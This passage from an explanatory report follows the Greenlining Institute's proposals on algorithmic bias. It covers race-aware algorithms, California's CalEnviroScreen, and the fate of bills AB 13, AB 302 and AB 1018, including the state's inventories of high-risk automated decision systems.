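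The legal risk therefore depends largely on how a company uses race data. It can keep the data out of the model and use it afterwards to check whether the results differ by race. Or it can feed race into the model, or rank each group separately as the admissions experiment did, so that an applicant's race affects the decision. *Ricci* and the 2023 ruling threaten the second approach much more than the first. Le's examples on the podcast were mostly about checking results. The 2021 report covers both approaches without settling when algorithms may use race. It calls for research and rule-making on that question, and for legal protection for companies that follow the rules.

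### Alice Lee's 2023 paper

The Greenlining Institute returned to the question in *Race Aware Algorithms* (2023), a paper by Alice Lee, a Berkeley master's student. Le helped guide the research, which included interviews with eight unnamed experts from the technology industry, universities and civil society. The interviewees agreed that race data is crucial for testing but were much warier of using it to make decisions. Lee concludes that companies should try every other method first. She would allow race as an input only in areas that civil rights law protects, such as housing, jobs and lending, and only after extremely careful testing.

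One of those other methods, which may be the paper's most useful addition to the 2021 report, is to have auditors check that a company has tested several models and chosen the least discriminatory. Companies often have this choice because several models can predict an outcome equally well while treating individuals or groups differently. The company needs race data to compare the models, but the one it picks doesn't have to use race.

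Getting the data is also a problem. Lee explains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders collect race data only to test themselves or to run special programmes for disadvantaged borrowers, while mortgage law requires them to collect it. She would lift the ban and have government set standards for collecting and protecting the data. Where people decline to state their race, she would estimate it from surname and address. She admits that this works poorly for Native Americans and multiracial people, and that communities under heavy surveillance have reason to distrust anyone who asks for more information.

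Her argument against removing proxies is less careful. She writes that nobody can know how closely a proxy correlates with race, but anyone with the race data she recommends collecting could measure it. She also says that removing proxies is neither feasible nor desirable, then praises a Meta system that did so. After a legal settlement over housing ads, Meta removed more than 50 variables that might reveal a protected characteristic. It then used estimates of users' race to check who was seeing the ads and adjusted their delivery. The example suggests removing proxies can be worthwhile if a company also tests the results.

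Lee published in May 2023, a month before the Supreme Court's admissions ruling. Her idea of algorithmic greenlining includes deliberately giving an advantage to historically disadvantaged racial groups and supporting affirmative action and reparations. That goes well beyond the 2021 report's example, which does not use race.

### Algorithmic greenlining and CalEnviroScreen

Le and Moya's example is CalEnviroScreen, a tool that California uses to rank neighbourhoods by pollution and by how vulnerable their residents are to it. In 2012 the Greenlining Institute helped pass SB 535, a state law that set aside a quarter of the money in the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund for disadvantaged communities. The fund holds what companies pay for the right to emit carbon. The California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA) adopted CalEnviroScreen to decide which communities qualified.

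The current version dates from July 2026. Its technical report, August, Bangia and colleagues (2026), *CalEnviroScreen 5.0*, lists 23 indicators. Fourteen measure pollution, including ozone, diesel particles, pesticides and nearby waste sites. The other nine describe residents, including rates of asthma, poverty and unemployment. Each census tract, a small area that the Census Bureau uses for its statistics, gets a score from 0 to 10 on each side, as Source Cooperative (2026), a site that hosts the data, explains. The tool multiplies the two:

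CalEnviroScreen score = pollution burden × population characteristics

The result runs from 0 to 100, and the tool ranks each tract against the rest of the state. Multiplying favours places that score badly on both sides. These three invented tracts all have the same average but very different scores:

| Invented tract | Pollution burden | Population characteristics | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
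| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 6 | 27 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 6 | 20 |

If California averaged the two scores instead, the tracts would tie. Tract C has the worst pollution the scale allows, but it ranks last because its residents are healthier or better off. California's choice of method is defensible because the same pollution does more damage to people who are already ill or poor.

None of the indicators is race. Le told EFF that the state instead chose data associated with redlining, such as pollution and unemployment, and used the kind of information that banks hold against applicants to help them. This largely avoids the legal problem with race-aware algorithms, since nobody gains or loses because of their race. Some legal risk may remain, because disparate treatment includes intent and an opponent could argue that officials picked the indicators to favour some racial groups. The tool's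 plain connection to pollution and health would be a strong answer.

When Le and Moya wrote, disadvantaged communities had received over $3 billion. The total since 2015 is now at least $7.2 billion, according to the California news organisation CalMatters (2026). The law has moved money, but these figures don't measure whether residents became healthier or better off. Legislators, not the tool, fixed the 25% share, and the tool's ranking helps decide which neighbourhoods can claim it.

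The tool's rankings depend on disputed judgements, though Le and Moya call its data "irrefutable". The January 2026 draft of the current version placed six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin in the top quarter of the state, the usual cut-off for priority funding, but the final version did not. Officials told CalMatters that they had added newer data and made minor corrections. Even a small change can move a tract near the cut-off from one side to the other.

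Benjamin Huynh, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins, told CalMatters that composite scores like this one are for exploring data and that nobody should base decisions on them. His example was indoor air quality, which the tool leaves out because the figures exist for San Francisco but not the whole state. The state replies that its method is transparent, works everywhere in California and follows the advice of the National Academies of Sciences. Both points are fair, because a statewide ranking needs comparable data from every tract and so will miss problems that only some places measure.

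The tool is also a partial answer to Le's question about public participation. The agency that maintains it worked with community groups on the new version, held seven workshops and received more than 100 comments, according to OEHHA's *Public Engagement*. The groups asked for an indicator on oil and gas wells, but wells are not widespread enough across California to have their own, so the agency combined them with small facilities that release toxic air pollution (OEHHA 2026). The groups also asked for more health data, which led to a new diabetes indicator. Residents changed the tool, but consultation cannot increase the share of tracts ranked in the top quarter, which is fixed at 25%.

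CalEPA can soften the formula's cut-off because the agency makes the final decision. In the summer of 2026 it proposed also including tribal lands, the 5% of tracts with the worst pollution scores, and tracts that overlap with the top quarter of the previous version. Brightline Defense, a San Francisco advocacy group, wanted it to go further and include the top 35%. Because the share of the fund is fixed, a longer list would mean more competition for it.

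CalEnviroScreen resembles the Market Value Analysis, the planning tool Le criticised in Governing. Both sort neighbourhoods using published indicators, several of which reflect past discrimination. The main difference is that California's law directs money to the places that score worst, whereas Le accused Detroit of using its map to withhold money from them. The comparison supports his view that the goal matters more than the technology.

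CalEnviroScreen also differs greatly from the algorithms a bank or an employer might use. It does not learn from past decisions or predict what anyone will do, and the state uses it to distribute public money that it does not expect back. A lender that favoured applicants from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods would have to absorb the losses from any extra defaults or find someone else to cover them. Le and Moya recognise part of this difficulty when they list companies' pursuit of profit among the barriers to greenlining, but their specific recommendation covers only government. They ask for laws that build measures of equity into the algorithms used to allocate public investment.

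## How was the work received, and what became of its proposals?

Le and Moya's 2021 report drew sympathetic press coverage and appeared in legislative documents, but California has enacted few of its proposals. The Greenlining Institute sponsored two state bills on automated decision systems, meaning it campaigned for them while a legislator carried them. AB 13 would originally have required businesses to test their software for bias, but its author repeatedly weakened it before the Legislature replaced its text entirely. AB 302, which became law in 2023, only requires the state to list the high-risk systems its own agencies use. Agencies reported none for the first list and six for the second.

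### Press and official reception

Tibken covered the report for the technology site CNET on the day it came out. *Concerns over biased algorithms grow as computers make more decisions* summarised the three remedies and quoted Le, who said the point was to "build the political will to start regulating AI". It also included a reply from Optum, which makes the hospital software that Le and Moya criticise. Optum said that the health provider in the study had tested the patient-selection tool but never used it to decide patients' care. If so, the case shows what the software would have done rather than harm to actual patients.

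In January 2022 Greenlining took its proposals to California's reparations task force, which studied the lasting effects of slavery and possible remedies. Gore-Mann and Le's list began with an inventory of the government's own high-impact systems, and this inventory became a legal requirement the following year. Their other short-term aims were risk assessments, tests for disparate impact and more expertise at regulators, while audits and algorithmic greenlining could come later.

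Legislators also read about the report in the analyses that committee staff write before a vote. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021) and *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023) both cite it for the claim that an algorithm in Detroit redirected money away from the city's poorest, mostly Black neighbourhoods. Staff presented this as fact, although the tool's maker disputes Le's account.

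### AB 13

Assemblymember Ed Chau introduced AB 13 in December 2020, after a similar bill of his died in committee. AB 13 would have required businesses to test their automated decision systems for bias and explain why any unequal treatment was legal. Le told Tibken that the bill might fail because it was too broad, and that Greenlining, its sponsor, hoped to focus on government systems first. Greenlining therefore wanted at least the first of the cuts later made to the bill.

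In March 2021 Chau limited the bill to software that the state buys. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021) explains how that version would have worked. The state could consider a bid to supply a high-risk system only if the company included an impact assessment, which would describe how the software worked, how the company had tested it and which groups it might harm. Within ten days of awarding the contract, the agency would file its own report on how it would use the system, train staff, audit the results and let people challenge them. The Department of Technology would publish both documents, apart from trade secrets.

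This was a practical way to enforce the idea, because the state could refuse to buy from a company that would not explain its product. By 24 June, however, the bill only directed agencies to "encourage" bidders to submit an assessment, and the department could choose whether to publish it. The agency's own report had shrunk to a short statement, mainly about how the public could see and correct results. The bill had also added an inventory of the high-risk systems that agencies already used.

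The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 9 supporters and 28 opponents that July. The supporters were mostly privacy and consumer groups and included TechEquity, where Le later worked. The opponents included associations of banks, insurers, carmakers, grocers and technology companies.

One of their main objections was that the definition of an automated decision system was vague. In April they had argued that it would cover a pocket calculator, because the bill described a system's output as having fewer "dimensions" than its inputs, and adding 1 and 2 turns two numbers into one. Assembly committee staff replied that joining two pieces of string gives another length, so the dimension stays the same. The opponents had the stronger argument about dimensions, since in computing each input number usually counts as one. But the bill was unlikely to cover calculators, because the definition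 also required the output to support or replace a human decision and materially affect people. By June the bill excluded calculators and spreadsheets by name, and in July Chau agreed to cover only systems that "substantially" assist or replace a discretionary decision.

Opponents also said the bill would deter bidders. They expected a voluntary assessment to become compulsory in practice, since a company that left it out would look worse than its rivals. The Senate committee suggested that making the assessment mandatory would also solve that problem. The companies had a stronger point about legal risk, because an assessment might amount to a written admission that their software broke California's civil rights law. The committee answered that a bidder who found a problem could fix it, and that if nobody could fix it, every bidder would be in the same position. That answer doesn't address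 the risk of a lawsuit. Le and Moya had taken that risk seriously enough to recommend legal protection for companies that follow the rules.

Finally, the opponents wanted legislators to wait for the California Privacy Protection Agency, which had to write its own rules on automated decisions. Le had joined the agency's board a few months earlier. The committee noted that the agency's task concerned businesses, while AB 13 by then concerned the state.

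Consumer Reports thought the bill was too weak even when assessments were mandatory. It wanted a ban on AI profiling that determines access to basic services such as housing and health care, and an independent body to judge the assessments. It also wanted vendors to report significant changes to their software, and the bill to cover systems that agencies build themselves. The last two proposals would have closed gaps in the bill, since a system can change after the state buys it and an agency can build a biased one itself.

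AB 13 never became the law Greenlining wanted. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, legislators "gutted and amended" it, meaning they kept the bill's number but replaced its text with provisions on a different subject.

### The Michigan and Arkansas cases

The Greenlining Institute's *Assembly Bill 13 (Chau)*, a fact sheet that lists Le as its contact, argued for the bill with three examples of government algorithms: one in Detroit, a Michigan program for detecting unemployment fraud, and an Arkansas program for allocating benefits under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes.

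Michigan's program ran from 2013 to 2015 with little staff oversight and was highly inaccurate, though sources differ on how many people it wrongly accused. The fact sheet says it wrongly accused 40,000 people, many of whom paid heavy fines, went bankrupt or lost their homes. The Senate committee gives the same number but adds that just under 8% of the charges proved legitimate on appeal, so 40,000 looks more like the total number accused. Gore-Mann and Le later showed the task force a newspaper headline that put the false accusations at 20,000, with an error rate of 93% in the cases a state review examined.

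Arkansas introduced its algorithm in 2016. An estimated 19% of beneficiaries wrongly lost some of their benefits, including home care and nursing visits. Legal aid lawyers sued and uncovered design flaws, coding mistakes and incorrect calculations. The court found that people could not effectively challenge a decision because they had no way of knowing what information went into it.

Neither case is evidence of algorithmic redlining. The fact sheet attributes the Arkansas cuts to "errors and inaccuracies" and gives no figures by race for either state. The mistakes hurt people with little money because they most need these benefits. But the cases are good arguments for impact assessments, which under AB 13 would have covered accuracy as well as discrimination. Testing before launch might have caught the faulty calculations, and a clear explanation would have helped people appeal. A voluntary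 assessment would have protected people much less, since the vendor of a badly tested product has a strong incentive not to submit one.

By 2023 Greenlining had an example that better fit its argument about race. In a statement quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it said the IRS's audit algorithm was three times as likely to select Black taxpayers, with no evidence that they evaded tax more often.

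### AB 302

Assemblymember Chris Ward's AB 302 kept the inventory from AB 13 and dropped everything that affected companies. The opposition disappeared:

| | AB 13 (2021) | AB 302 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly privacy committee | 9–0 | 11–0 |
| Assembly appropriations committee | 12–3 | 11–0 |
| Full Assembly | 52–16 | 79–0 |
| Senate governmental organization committee | 8–3 | 15–0 |
| Supporters listed by the Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 10 |
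| Opponents listed by the Senate Judiciary Committee | 28 | None |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2023. Every year until 2029, the Department of Technology must report on each high-risk system that a state agency uses, develops or proposes. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces discretionary decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. The department must describe the decision, the data, any research on whether the system works, and the measures in place, "if any", to prevent bias and let people contest results. An agency that has taken no such measures can say so and still use the system. The law covers California State University but not the University of California, the courts or local government.

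The California Department of Technology (2025) sent its first survey to 204 agencies. It gives the number of replies as both 198 and 197, and none declared a high-risk system, which was hard to believe. *California admits using high-risk AI*, a CalMatters story carried by the San Diego broadcaster KPBS, points out that the prison service had used software called COMPAS to assess prisoners for at least ten years. The state's employment department had also used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020.

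The second inventory came out in June 2026. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* covers 182 agencies, a lower number partly because it counts the State University once instead of campus by campus. Three agencies reported six systems in use:

| System | Agency | What it does | How people can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Uses an interview to assess prisoners' needs and recommend programmes | Staff can override the score |
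| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Predicts a felony arrest within three years of release | Appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Recommends penalties for parole violations and whether to end parole | Parole staff can override the recommendation |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in online exams | Students can appeal |
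| Turnitin AI writing detection | California State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work | Staff review, then appeal |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | Ranks unemployment claims by risk of fraud | Staff review, then a hearing before a judge |

A fourth agency, the Department of Cannabis Control, was developing a tool to check whether packaging appeals to children. The State University had also tried using a language model to screen job applicants and dropped it.

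The California Static Risk Assessment is the tool closest to Le and Moya's argument about data. It scores people from 1 to 5 using their age, gender and criminal record. Prisoners who score 5 are excluded from programmes for serving time in the community and are supervised more strictly on parole. The prison service says that automation reduces human bias in these scores. But the tool predicts arrests, which also depend on where police look, as Le and Moya argue about predictive policing. The inventory records that researchers have revalidated the scoring, but it doesn't include error rates by race.

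None of the other five entries gives results by race either, so the public now knows that these systems exist but not whether they discriminate. The Turnitin entry comes closest, because it mentions studies in which AI detectors wrongly flagged students, especially non-native English speakers. The entry for Proctorio, which tracks students' faces and eyes, lists no bias audit.

### Why the answer changed, and what is still missing

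The California Department of Technology attributes the change from none to six to more thorough checking, according to KPBS. Its staff met agencies and asked how their systems worked. However, the department describes interviews only with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Such interviews can remove systems from the list, as they did with seven from six agencies, including traffic research tools and cybersecurity software, but they are much less likely to uncover a system that an agency never mentioned.

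The department's reading of the law may also leave gaps. The department says the areas named in the law, such as housing, education and credit, do not include tax. But the law lists those areas after the word "including", so they appear to be examples. The department also accepted unemployment benefits and cannabis licensing, which are not on the list. Under its stated reading, California could leave out an audit algorithm like the federal one that Greenlining cited in arguing for AB 302.

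Victoria Copeland of UCLA and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law make the broader case against the law in a July 2026 CalMatters commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail*. When they requested the records underlying the first inventory, they received one spreadsheet with "no" beside every agency. They object that agencies report on themselves, nobody verifies the answers, and there is no penalty for a wrong one. They also name two systems missing from the second inventory. One helps determine how many hours of home care disabled people receive, and the other predicts the health risks of people on Medi-Cal, California's version of Medicaid.

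Those are strong criticisms of AB 302, but the state could address most of them without abandoning transparency. It could check agencies' answers against purchasing records, give an outside auditor the power to search for systems, and penalise agencies that conceal them. Even the weak version has been useful, because the first inventory's implausible result gave journalists something to test and the next inventory recorded details of six systems.

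Copeland and Glaberson's deeper objection is that transparency laws accept the use of these systems and make them harder to remove by building a bureaucracy around them. California's experience doesn't show that, because the prison service had already relied on COMPAS for years before anyone had to report it. But they are right that listing a harmful system cannot stop its use. A 2026 bill, SB 1248, would have prohibited state employees from relying solely on an automated system to make a decision, but it died in the appropriations process, KPBS reports.

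### The privacy agency's rules and AB 1018

The inventory does not cover banks, landlords or private employers, which make most of the decisions in Le and Moya's cases. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules, completed in September 2025, do apply to businesses. The law behind them, as quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, calls for rights to opt out of automated decisions and to get meaningful information about the logic involved. Le sat on the agency's five-member board for part of the time it was working on the rules, but that alone does not show how much he influenced them.

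AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have come closer to what the 2021 report proposed. It covered both the developers and the users of systems that make or influence important decisions, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The Greenlining Institute supported the bill in its *Comment Letter || AB 1018, The Automated Decisions Safety Act* because the bill required testing for bias before use and gave people the right to an explanation, to correct errors and to appeal.

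The bill passed the Assembly and two Senate committees. In September 2025, Bauer-Kahan delayed it a year to allow more time for talks with the governor's office and more than 70 opponents, LAist reported. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) called this a pause rather than a retreat. She revived the bill in a much narrower form in August 2026, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). It did not pass the Senate before the session ended and is now dead, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

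Workers did gain some protection that year. Alajaji (2026) reports in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* that Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, and AB 1883, which together regulate automated decisions and surveillance at work.
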